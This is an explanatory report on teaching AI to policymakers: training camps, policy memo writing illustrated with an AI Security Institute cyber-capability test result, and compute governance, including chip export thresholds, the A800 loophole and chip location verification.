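1. Multiply pages by the current number to get a prediction: 2 × 1 = 2 minutes.
2. Subtract the prediction from the true answer to get the error: 6 − 2 = 4.
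3. Multiply the error by the number of pages and by 0.1, which keeps the steps small: 4 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.
4. Add the result to the number, which becomes 1.8, and start again.

The second round gives 2.28 and the third about 2.57. The number keeps moving closer to 3, the right answer, although nobody programmed in the rule that reading takes three minutes a page. Developers train large models by the same kind of repeated correction, but with billions of such numbers and vast amounts of text.

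The exercise also makes training compute easy to understand. Each round takes five operations (three multiplications, a subtraction and an addition), so the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would allow 20 trillion trillion rounds. Fine-tuning adds to the count because it means doing more rounds with new examples, but releasing the weights adds nothing because it only means giving somebody else the final number. An aide who has done the exercise by hand is likely to notice what is wrong with counting a "substantial modification" as training compute.

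### Asking the same question twenty times

Officials often judge an AI system by a single demonstration, and a second exercise shows why that is weak evidence. Chatbots usually choose each next word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time.

An official could give a chatbot the text of the FRONTIER Act and ask whether releasing a model's weights counts as a "substantial modification", which it does under the bill's definition. The official asks ten times, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, then ten more times with a leading question: "Releasing the weights isn't a substantial modification, is it?" Suppose the chatbot gets 7 of 10 right with the plain wording and 4 of 10 with the leading one.

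Chance alone might explain why the chatbot did worse with the leading question. If the wording made no difference, the chatbot would still have given 11 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and only luck would have decided which wording got which. Anyone can imitate this by writing "right" on 11 cards and "wrong" on 9, shuffling them, and dealing ten to each wording.

There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten cards for the plain wording. In 34,166 of them, the ten cards include seven or more right answers, and in another 34,166 they include four or fewer. So luck alone produces a gap of three or more in 68,332 of the 184,756 deals, or 37%. The wording may still matter, but 20 answers are too few for the official to tell. If the chatbot had scored 70 of 100 against 40 of 100, luck would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries.

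Asking only once in each wording is much worse. Suppose the chatbot's true success rates are 70% with one wording and 40% with the other. The better wording wins 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6), the worse one wins 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), and the rest are ties. Choosing which attempt to show makes a demonstration even more misleading. A presenter who runs the 40% wording three times and keeps the best attempt has a success to show 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

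A class can get a more reliable result by pooling its answers. If 24 people each ask the question five times in each wording, they'll have 120 answers per wording to compare. But this tests only how the chatbot handles one clause of one bill, so a serious evaluation needs many different questions.

### What teachers learned, and what they changed

Mykel Kochenderfer, who has long taught at the Stanford camp, says "the value flows in both directions" because teaching officials helps faculty understand the officials' challenges and priorities. HAI adds that participants' questions have given researchers new perspectives for their work, but gives no example.

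Ahmed Fetit, an Imperial mentor who teaches AI for health care, said that talking to policy officials had made him think about the long-term consequences of new technology for the National Health Service as well as the immediate difficulties of introducing it (Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice*). A researcher who tests a diagnostic tool on past scans could easily overlook how it would affect a hospital over ten years.

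Imperial College London has changed its eight-week course considerably. In the earliest version, *AI Fundamentals Course*, the third week covered the practical use of language models. In *AI Fundamentals 2025* (2025), that week covered agents and models that reason through a problem before answering. The course that began on 2 October 2026 covers agents in parts of two weeks, adds the testing of models and agents, and includes seminars on geopolitics and liability.

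Progress in AI explains the extra time on agents. The seminars on geopolitics and liability look more like a response to officials, since the mathematicians who lead the course would not obviously choose those subjects. Imperial says it designed the course with civil servants, and the course's leader, Tom Coates, has worked part-time for the government's Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser since 2022. But neither Imperial nor Stanford appears to have attributed a particular change to an official's question.

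### How quickly a course goes out of date

At the last session for Imperial's 2025 fellows, Coates lectured on how far reasoning models had developed since the fellowship began nine months earlier. The staff who went to Stanford in 2023 have more to catch up on. Stanford HAI's (2023) account of that camp lists sessions on subjects such as health care, climate and online harm but doesn't mention agents, which had a one-hour session by 2025.

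HAI's answer in 2023 was that it wanted staff to leave with a "conceptual framework" for understanding today's technology and anticipating tomorrow's. This answer works well for some material. A system's capabilities may change within months, but an explanation of how training adjusts a model's numbers, or why a single demonstration proves little, will stay true for much longer.

It is therefore puzzling that Stanford HAI seems to have dropped some of the material that would have stayed useful longest. Its 2025 programme had a 45-minute introduction to neural networks and how they learn, taught by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, according to HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025). House rules require this filing from anyone who pays for staff travel. The 2026 agenda lists no equivalent, nor does it list the three-hour crisis simulation from earlier years, in which staff had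 to use what they had heard.

Repeat contact is the other obvious remedy. Imperial invites former fellows to later workshops and events, where they can hear what has changed.

### Satisfaction, learning and use

There is plenty of evidence that participants like these courses. Agbeko Petty, a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee, called the 2023 camp a remarkable opportunity that every congressional staffer should take. A British civil servant described Imperial's eight-week course as "absolutely excellent". HAI reported a 40% rise in applications in 2023, though interest in AI was rising generally that year.

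None of this shows how much anyone learned. Petty reported leaving with a more nuanced understanding of AI, and may well have done so, but people are poor judges of their own knowledge. One senior Home Office official said they had thought their understanding of AI was reasonable before the Imperial fellowship, and that it then improved significantly. If the official was wrong beforehand, they could be wrong afterwards too. A short test at the start and end would be more convincing, with questions such as whether fine-tuning a model or releasing its weights adds to its training compute.

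Evidence of use is rarer, and the best comes from Imperial. Colin Wilson, a deputy director in the government's Office for Life Sciences, was working on trust in medical AI. He told the Imperial Policy Forum that the fellowship "completely changed my understanding" and took his work in a new direction. This is an unusually clear example of conceptual use because Wilson says what changed, but it is one person's account, published by the organisers.

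It is harder to show that teachers and students stay in touch afterwards. Fetit, Wilson's mentor, invited him to speak at an event on AI in health care in July 2025, but the fellowship was still running then. A better example is a paper on how far Britain's armed forces should control their own AI, which two academics wrote in consultation with the Ministry of Defence after a fellowship pairing. Imperial says the project led to further collaboration between the ministry and a group called the Trusted AI Alliance, and a second joint product would make this a lasting collaboration.

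HAI has pointed to the careers of its former participants, including one who joined President Biden's cabinet. But it recruits mid-level and senior staff who are interested in technology policy, and many of them would have done well without the three-day course at Stanford.

At the final session for Imperial's fellows in 2025, specialists from the government's AI incubator and its Evaluation Task Force told them to take measurements before introducing an AI system and to use random selection where they could. The same methods would give better evidence about courses. If Stanford has more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lot, then give the same test a few months later to those who attended and those who didn't.

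### Who pays and who speaks

Critics worry that companies will use these courses to shape what officials think about AI. The worry is best founded for trips that the industry organises itself. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an industry non-profit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin. They met executives and lobbyists from companies, including Google and Nvidia, that want Congress to override state AI laws. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Sludge, 2026) describes another group, full of lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI, that took senior aides to visit AI companies in San Francisco and London. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) reports that watchdog groups are usually missing from the agendas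 of sponsored trips.

Such travel has grown quickly. LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024) counted 24 privately funded trips about AI in 2022, about 80 in 2023, and 89 in 2024 with months left in the year.

The Stanford camp is different because a university pays for it. In 2025 it spent $1,702 on one House committee employee, nearly half of it on flights and other long-distance travel. HAI's Russell Wald said in 2023 that his division takes no corporate money, according to *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, Best of AI's summary of a press report. The summary lists the McGovern Foundation, a charity, as a funder. Another organiser said the camp didn't promote any particular policy. But the press report quoted in *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023) called the camp "inextricably tied to industry", because of its speakers and because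 HAI's donors include the founder of LinkedIn.

Wald's reply addresses funding but not the choice of speakers. In 2025 the speakers included OpenAI's chief financial officer and the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. Moore reported the following month that both companies had recently promised money to a $100 million political fund that opposes stricter AI rules. For the 2026 keynote dinner, HAI invited Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose sales depend partly on export controls. The guests included a lawyer for the House committee on competition with China.

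Officials need to hear from companies, which know things about frontier AI that nobody else does. The camp also had speakers who would disagree with the companies. Deborah Raji, who works on holding AI developers to account, taught the 2026 session on governance with Rob Reich, a co-author of a book about where big technology companies went wrong. The booklet discloses many of the teachers' company ties, including that one of the two professors who taught the session on chips advises TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker.

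The universities that run these courses have their own interests. HAI told the staff in its welcome letter that American leadership in AI requires "sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem", and two of the recipients worked for the committees that decide federal spending. Imperial took its fellows to a workshop with several of its AI start-ups. Imperial may be right about the value of AI in government, but officials who attend will probably hear more about adopting AI than about refusing it.

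It's hard to tell from a course's agenda whether it changes what officials worry about. Daniel Park, a lawyer for Senator Josh Hawley, came to the 2026 camp especially interested in AI alignment and control, which means making AI systems do what people intend and stopping them when they don't. The camp's session on risk was mainly about safety in things like driverless cars and aircraft. That focus may reflect the background of Kochenderfer, who taught the session and is known for his work on preventing aircraft collisions, rather than the companies' influence. HAI could find out more by asking staff what worries them most about AI when they arrive and again when they leave.

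## How machine learning researchers learn to write for policymakers

Researchers who write for officials usually have only one chance to explain something, whereas in person they can see when an official is lost and explain again. The standard document is the policy memo, which sets out the question, the options and a recommendation for a decision-maker. Researchers tend to find memos hard to write at first because the format goes against habits that help them publish papers.

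| | Research paper | Policy memo |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Question, method, results, conclusion | Recommendation, then the reasons for it |
| Length | As long as the method requires | One or two pages |
| Doubt | Error bars, and a section on limitations near the end | Next to the claim it affects |
| What counts as a result | A new finding that others can check | An answer that helps someone choose |
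| Who may act on it | Anyone | The official who receives it |

*Insight from Ann Hardman, Foreign Officer at U.S. Department of State* compares the academic paper to a mystery novel with a surprise ending. Policymakers don't have time to reach the ending, so Hardman tells new writers to state their conclusions first. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Practitioner Insight*, one official wants a page or less and another wants about two. A writer for GovLoop used to teach young think tank researchers that a memo should be short enough to read in a ten-minute taxi ride.

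### Why the decision comes first

*Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports that policymakers said they read in detail only 27% of what they receive and never get to another 35%. If the recommendation comes first, a reader who stops after one paragraph still knows what the author wants, and one who continues can judge each fact by whether it supports the recommendation.

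The memo also has to reach someone with the legal power to act. Harvard Kennedy School's *How to Write a Policy Memo* (2026) suggests asking of the reader, "is this problem hers to solve?" The answer isn't always obvious. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, would extend security duties to more companies but split enforcement between several bodies. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office would regulate IT contractors, while the energy department and the energy regulator would oversee companies that remotely control large amounts of household electricity use. The Information Commissioner therefore probably wouldn't act on a memo about car chargers.

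Officials will hear about the cost from the finance ministry and about the opposition from the opponents, even if the memo mentions neither. An official whose memo left them out will be unprepared and may not trust its author again. Harvard's guide uses overcrowded schools as an example and compares the options by political, operational and financial feasibility. Adding desks is affordable but fails the other two tests. The example has no column for how well each option would work, which a researcher could usefully add.

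### One test result as an abstract and a memo

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). The abstract and memo below are invented, but the results in them are real. A researcher might begin with this:

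> We test how well Claude Mythos Preview can carry out cyberattacks autonomously, using a 32-step simulated attack that we estimate would take humans 20 hours. Over 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of the 10 attempts. Its performance was still improving at the token limit. It did not complete a second simulation, which focused on operational technology. Neither simulation includes active defenders or penalises actions that would trigger alerts, so the results may not generalise to hardened environments.

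A policy practitioner might write these questions in the margin:

- What do you want the minister to do, and does she have the power to do it?
- Did the model break in by itself, or did you let it in?
- What is a token? (It is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which a model reads and writes.)
- Is 3 out of 10 good news or bad news?
- Would a properly defended company have stopped it?
- What will this cost, and who will complain?

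The memo goes to the Secretary of State because the Bill would let them add duties through secondary legislation (detailed rules that don't need a new Act). This power has raised concern about executive overreach, according to TRT World's *New law seeks to forge Britain’s digital shield* (2025).

> **To:** Secretary of State
> **Subject:** Basic duties under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill
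> **Date:** April 2026
>
> We recommend that you propose duties on prompt security updates, access controls and activity logs in this year's consultation on rules under the Bill, which would let you impose them by regulation. This month the AI Security Institute gave an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. The model took over the network, which had no active defenders, in 3 of 10 attempts. Humans would need about 20 hours to do the same. It did not complete a second simulation, focused on industrial systems. The test did not penalise the model for triggering alarms, so we do not know whether it could attack a well-defended company. A larger computing budget would probably improve its results. Newly regulated firms will probably object to the cost of the duties, which we have not estimated, and critics may say the Bill gives ministers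 too much power. If you wait, weakly defended firms will face better models before these duties are in place.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Added: a recommendation and the power to carry it out | The abstract gave the minister nothing to decide |
| Added: the testers directed the model and gave it access | Other researchers would assume this, but a minister might think the model broke in on its own initiative |
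| Added: cost, opposition and the effect of waiting | The minister has to defend the decision |
| Cut: the number of steps and the average completed | The minister can't tell which steps matter |
| Cut: the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 | It doesn't affect what companies should do, though it would belong in a memo about regulating AI developers |
| Reworded: the token limit | The minister needs to know that the model could probably do better, but not the number of tokens |
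| Kept: "simulated", "3 of 10" and the missing defences | Without them the result sounds stronger than it is |
| Kept: the failed second simulation | The Bill covers energy and water, which depend on industrial systems |

The shorter claim that the model "can take over a company network" leaves out the failures and the conditions. "30%" looks more precise than ten attempts allow, since the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With "3 of 10", the reader can at least see how small the test was.

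The minister might also find 3 out of 10 reassuring. But an attacker who could keep trying, with a 30% chance each time, would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). This assumes that failures have no consequences, as in the simulation. In a defended network, the first failed attempt could alert somebody. The memo therefore has to mention that the simulation doesn't penalize setting off alarms, because this affects how the minister should interpret the score.

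The April memo must also keep the date and the model's name, because it was out of date within weeks. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the institute reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the first simulation is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since luck alone would produce a gap that large 37% of the time, just as in the chatbot exercise. The success on the second simulation makes real improvement more likely.

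### When to write something else

Sinai, a former US deputy chief technology officer, points out that memos are sometimes the wrong tool. If the government has published a proposal and asked for comments, a researcher should send a consultation response instead. *A New Cyber Order* (Arzuaga, 2026) reported that the government planned to consult during 2026 on detailed rules under the Bill. A response should answer the questions in the consultation document, since officials will probably sort replies by question. A researcher could use the simulation to support a proposal on activity logs, but a general warning about AI might not fit under any question.

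Hearing testimony is for a committee that wants information on the public record. The witness usually submits a written statement, speaks for a few minutes and then takes questions. Politicians and journalists may quote a single sentence, so each sentence has to be accurate by itself. A witness discussing a simulated network should say "simulated network" every time, even if it sounds repetitive.

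Once a legislator has decided what to do, somebody has to write the legislative text, which can't rely on a covering explanation because its words will have legal force. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an amendment, backed by 11 British MPs from three parties, that would give a minister emergency powers over AI. If the law defined a dangerous model as one that can complete the 32-step simulation, it would keep that definition until Parliament amended it. But the institute expects tests without defences, like this one, to become too easy to separate the most capable models.

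A spoken briefing suits a policymaker who is new to the subject or whose questions the author can't predict. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 first meetings with British parliamentarians and their staff. She works for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up possible next steps earlier. She also thinks a briefer should care more about being competent than sounding confident.

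Over 100 parliamentarians have backed her campaign's statement, so her advice is probably good for winning support. Their backing is weaker evidence that the advice helps policymakers understand an issue accurately, which she doesn't report testing.

### Drafts, mock briefings and memo tests

Most teaching of memo writing relies on redrafting. Harvard Kennedy School's *Memo Review* assesses the strengths and weaknesses of policy memos in 25 posts. Harvard also tells students to give a friend only the first paragraph and ask what the problem is. For a machine learning researcher, a policy practitioner would be a better reader than a colleague, who could fill in whatever the paragraph left out.

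MIT Communication Lab's *Policy Memo* presents the same data on renewable electricity in New England in four ways: a paragraph of numbers, a table, a graph, and a sentence stating the main point, which is that renewable generation is still growing, but more slowly each year. A reader could work this out from the paragraph of numbers, but a busy reader would probably miss it.

Mock briefings also make writers answer questions under pressure. The Foreign Service Journal (2015) describes courses in which students write a joint report with one set of recommendations, then defend it before a panel of senior practitioners, many of them retired. The teachers had to edit heavily as students moved from academic writing to policy analysis.

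The TechCongress application includes a policy memo, and new fellows study sample memos in a workshop during orientation. Khan writes that language models can help applicants brainstorm and edit the memo, but that selectors notice when a model has written large parts of an essay. Selectors will presumably miss some cases, so a memo written at home is now a weaker test of skill. The Horizon Institute for Public Service also interviews applicants and gives them short paid work tests. A spoken defense of a memo would be harder to fake.

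### Which formats policymakers read and trust

In the most relevant experiment, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI in late 2021 (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the organisation that sent them. Compared with the last group, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, but the gap between the two is too small to call stories better. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

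Engagement meant clicking a link, registering for a webinar, or attending one. The experiment therefore measured what got legislators' attention, but not what they believed or used. It also took place before most of them had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT.

Dodson and colleagues compared formats more directly by randomly giving 331 local US officials one of four briefs about zoning and obesity: a standard version, one with stories, one that presented risks more clearly, and one that did both. No version did significantly better than the others, and 42% of the officials said they were likely to use the brief they saw. Fewer than 5% of the officials invited completed the survey, so the sample may overrepresent people who like reading briefs.

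Content seemed to matter more than format. Ninety-two percent of the officials said local data was important in choosing what to work on. For a memo about cyberattacks, that might mean an example from the reader's own department. A health minister would probably care about the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which provides pathology services to the National Health Service. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the attack led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost the public £32.7 million. But it happened long before Mythos Preview existed, so it shows how much damage an attack can do, not how likely AI makes one. A careless writer could also present the £32.7 million as the cost of the new duties, when it is the cost of the harm.

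Health research supports including a recommendation in a brief. *Policymaker experiences with rapid response briefs to address health-system and technology questions* reports that the lack of recommendations in short briefs frustrated all but one of the Ugandan policymakers who tried them. Readers also seem to trust different formats about equally. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* describes a trial in which average credibility ratings ranged from 4.4 to 4.5 out of 5.

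Readers can like a brief without acting on it. *Use and effectiveness of policy briefs as a knowledge transfer tool*, a review of 22 studies, found that people generally consider briefs useful, credible and easy to understand. But Britain's Food Standards Agency classes briefs as "non-effective", mainly because they do little about institutional barriers. For example, an official with no budget or legal power can't act on a brief, however good it is.

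### Does simplifying lead to overstatement?

Many researchers dislike memos because they expect the caveats to disappear. They have some reason to worry. Harvard's guide recommends using the first half of a memo to create urgency, which is easier if the writer leaves out caveats such as the one about missing defenders.

News coverage of the April result shows how this happens. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word doesn't appear in the institute's post, where the institute called the model "a step up". Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, instead emphasised that the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A minister who read only one of the headlines could come away too worried or not worried enough.

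An exaggerated memo may do the most harm to readers who are new to a subject. *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* describes a study in which a policy brief led many more people to form an opinion about how strong the evidence was, but did less to change existing opinions. If readers of AI policy memos respond the same way, a later correction would have less effect than the original exaggeration.

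Several practices are meant to prevent this. Abigail Linnington, a retired army colonel who teaches policy writing, advises writers in *Insight from Abigail Linnington* to keep facts and analysis separate from their own judgement. Duke University tells students to include counterarguments, caveats and reservations. In *Quick Tips on Writing Policy Memos*, Wilcoxen says a memo should contain all the facts policymakers would need to reach their own conclusions. This can be hard to do within a one-page limit, so the writer should also be ready to hand over the full source.

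Someone who ran the test should read the final version, because a policy writer may not know which words are essential. An aide or journalist may shorten the memo again, so a caveat is safest in the same sentence as the result. For this reason, the sentence about 3 of 10 attempts includes the phrase "which had no active defenders."

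## Hardware experts and policy analysts on chip and compute rules

Compute governance, the use of rules about AI chips and computing power to steer AI development, grew out of years of engineers and policy analysts working on the same problems. Some laws now include measures similar to their proposals. The best-known failure was an American export rule that a chip company satisfied by changing one specification of its chip.

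### From supply chains to inspections

In 2018 Tim Hwang wrote one of the first papers on how computing power would shape AI's effects on society. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, explained why advanced AI needs specialised chips. A year later, they and their colleague Dahlia Peterson described who supplies each step of chipmaking. An official could learn from this work where a government might cut off supply, but not how to check what people do with chips they already own.

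Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, worked on the second problem. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check each other's large training runs (Chinchilla is a language model). It has three parts:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including its data and settings, and inspectors test whether that record would have produced those weights.
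3. Governments keep a register of who owns each chip, so that inspectors can choose chips at random and look for tampering.

Inspectors can keep the number of checks small by picking chips at random. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 1% of a company's chips. One random check misses it 99% of the time, but 230 checks all miss it only about 10% of the time (0.99²³⁰), whether the company owns 50,000 chips or a million.

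Shavit applied the same reasoning to a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

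If governments lowered the limit to 10²⁴, the number of checks would rise about tenfold, because a smaller run uses fewer chips. As with the seismic stations at Geneva, an engineer can work out how many checks each limit would require, but somebody with political authority has to choose the limit.

Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the plan needs, and that nobody had a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The paper listed problems for others to solve, and several people went on to work on them.

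### Nineteen authors and four properties

Lennart Heim and Miles Brundage, who both commented on Shavit's paper, were already working on a larger one, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). It argues that governments can steer AI more easily through computing power than through data, algorithms or talent.

The 19 authors included Heim, who had trained as a computer engineer; Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI; Diane Coyle, an economist; Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer; and Janet Egan, who had worked on technology policy in the Australian prime minister's department. The paper lists eight primary authors and does not specify who wrote which part, but its references show where some of the ideas came from. Heim and Konstantin Pilz had studied the size and number of large data centres. Egan and Heim had proposed that cloud companies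 check the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing power.

Chips looked governable because of four properties, each with a weakness that the paper also describes.

| Property | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts | Owners can hide a data centre, and outsiders can't see what its chips are doing |
| Excludable | Only one user at a time can use a chip's capacity, and its holder can refuse access | Anyone can copy a trained model once its weights are public |
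| Quantifiable | Anyone can count chips and measure their speed, memory and links | The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do |
| Made by few firms | One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips | Countries that lose access have a reason to build their own supply chain |

Some of the paper's best arguments use engineering facts to answer legal or political objections. For example, critics feared that monitoring computing power would mean monitoring everybody's computers. Sastry and colleagues replied that rules could exempt consumer devices, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

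The authors acknowledged that they disagreed about which policies were desirable. Five of them worked for OpenAI, which such rules would cover and which might gain if the rules kept out smaller rivals, a danger the authors raise in the paper. None of them listed a chipmaker or a government as their institution, although those two groups would have to carry out most of the ideas.

### Counting the operations in a training run

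A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. To use one, a developer must be able to estimate training compute in advance, and a regulator must be able to check it. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. For each token, making a prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter.

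Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, so this model is at 63% of the threshold. A developer who kept the model the same size would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

A regulator can check the figure by counting chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that one Nvidia A100 working at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 30% of full speed, the model needs about 110,000 chip-weeks, such as 10,000 A100s for 11 weeks. A cloud company could confirm this from its own records without looking at the model.

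Deciding which operations count is harder. A recital in the EU's AI Act (an explanatory passage before the legal articles) includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters wrote 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × (400 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting them raises the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵, which puts the trained model over the threshold. An engineer can calculate the extra operations but needs someone who can interpret the Act to say whether they count.

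Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run. They argue that research linking compute to ability is about that run, that fine-tuning adds little compute, and that developers who adapt somebody else's model would otherwise have to keep remeasuring it. Fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as the main run, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. This argument has weakened since 2024 because developers now use much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used for that reinforcement learning.

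### How the A800 passed the 2022 rule

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions at once:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number it works on
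- a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips

The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link speed is exactly 600, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a link speed of 400. The A800 didn't meet the second condition, so the rule didn't cover it.

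BIS sensibly considered link speed, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas a gaming chip works mostly alone. Its mistake was to exempt chips that were only slightly slower at either computing or exchanging data. Suppose chips with the faster link spend a fifth of their time exchanging data and can't compute while they do. At 400 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes one and a half times as long, so each training step takes 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 times as long. The buyer could make up for most of that slowdown by buying about 10% more chips.

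In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule. It also added a test for smaller chips, because a company could otherwise cut one powerful chip into several weaker ones and sell them together. This test divides the processing score by the chip's area in square millimetres. The rule also covers a chip that scores at least 1,600 if the result is at least 5.92.

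| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Score per square millimetre | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | Not covered | Covered |
| A third of an A800 (imaginary) | 1,664 | 400 | 6.04 | Not covered | Covered |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under a separate limit of 2,400 for less densely packed chips. It also had fast memory, which helps more with running a model than with training one.

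The engineers who best understood the rule's weak point worked for the company it restricted. Before publishing the rule, BIS could have asked an independent chip designer to find the easiest way around the draft, and I suspect the designer would have found something like the A800 in an afternoon. According to Sastry and colleagues, when BIS later revised the controls, it invited public comments on ways to stop controlled chips from being used together in large numbers.

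One such idea is to let a chip exchange data freely within a small approved group but only very slowly outside it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that exporters could sell these limited chips to countries that can't buy ordinary ones. The cut in speed would be much deeper than the one that produced the A800. Sastry and colleagues warn that the restriction could slow legitimate work.

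### Signal delay and the location of a chip

Export controls can also fail after a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China.

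One way to catch this is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server in a known place sends a challenge that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored on it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer comes back after 1 millisecond, the round trip was at most 300 km, so the chip is at most 150 km from the server.

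maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables don't run straight, and the chip needs time to reply. These delays can only make a chip look further away. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur accepts only answers that arrive within 5 milliseconds, which means any chip that passes is within 750 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, can't pass, because its answer would take at least 17 milliseconds.

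A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be in China or the local network may be busy. Officials therefore have to decide how many failures should lead to an inspection, and what to do about a chip that doesn't answer because it is in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that the method shows little during shipping and storage. Near a border, one server may not be enough, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine delays from several servers to narrow down the area. Someone who stole a chip's secret key could also answer for it from another place. Shavit had already identified stolen keys as a danger to any such system.

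In-person inspections also have weaknesses. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to replace the missing ones, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that companies submit their representatives' credentials in advance, and that inspectors check these against the people they meet and test that the equipment works. They would use signal delay as the first check, and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

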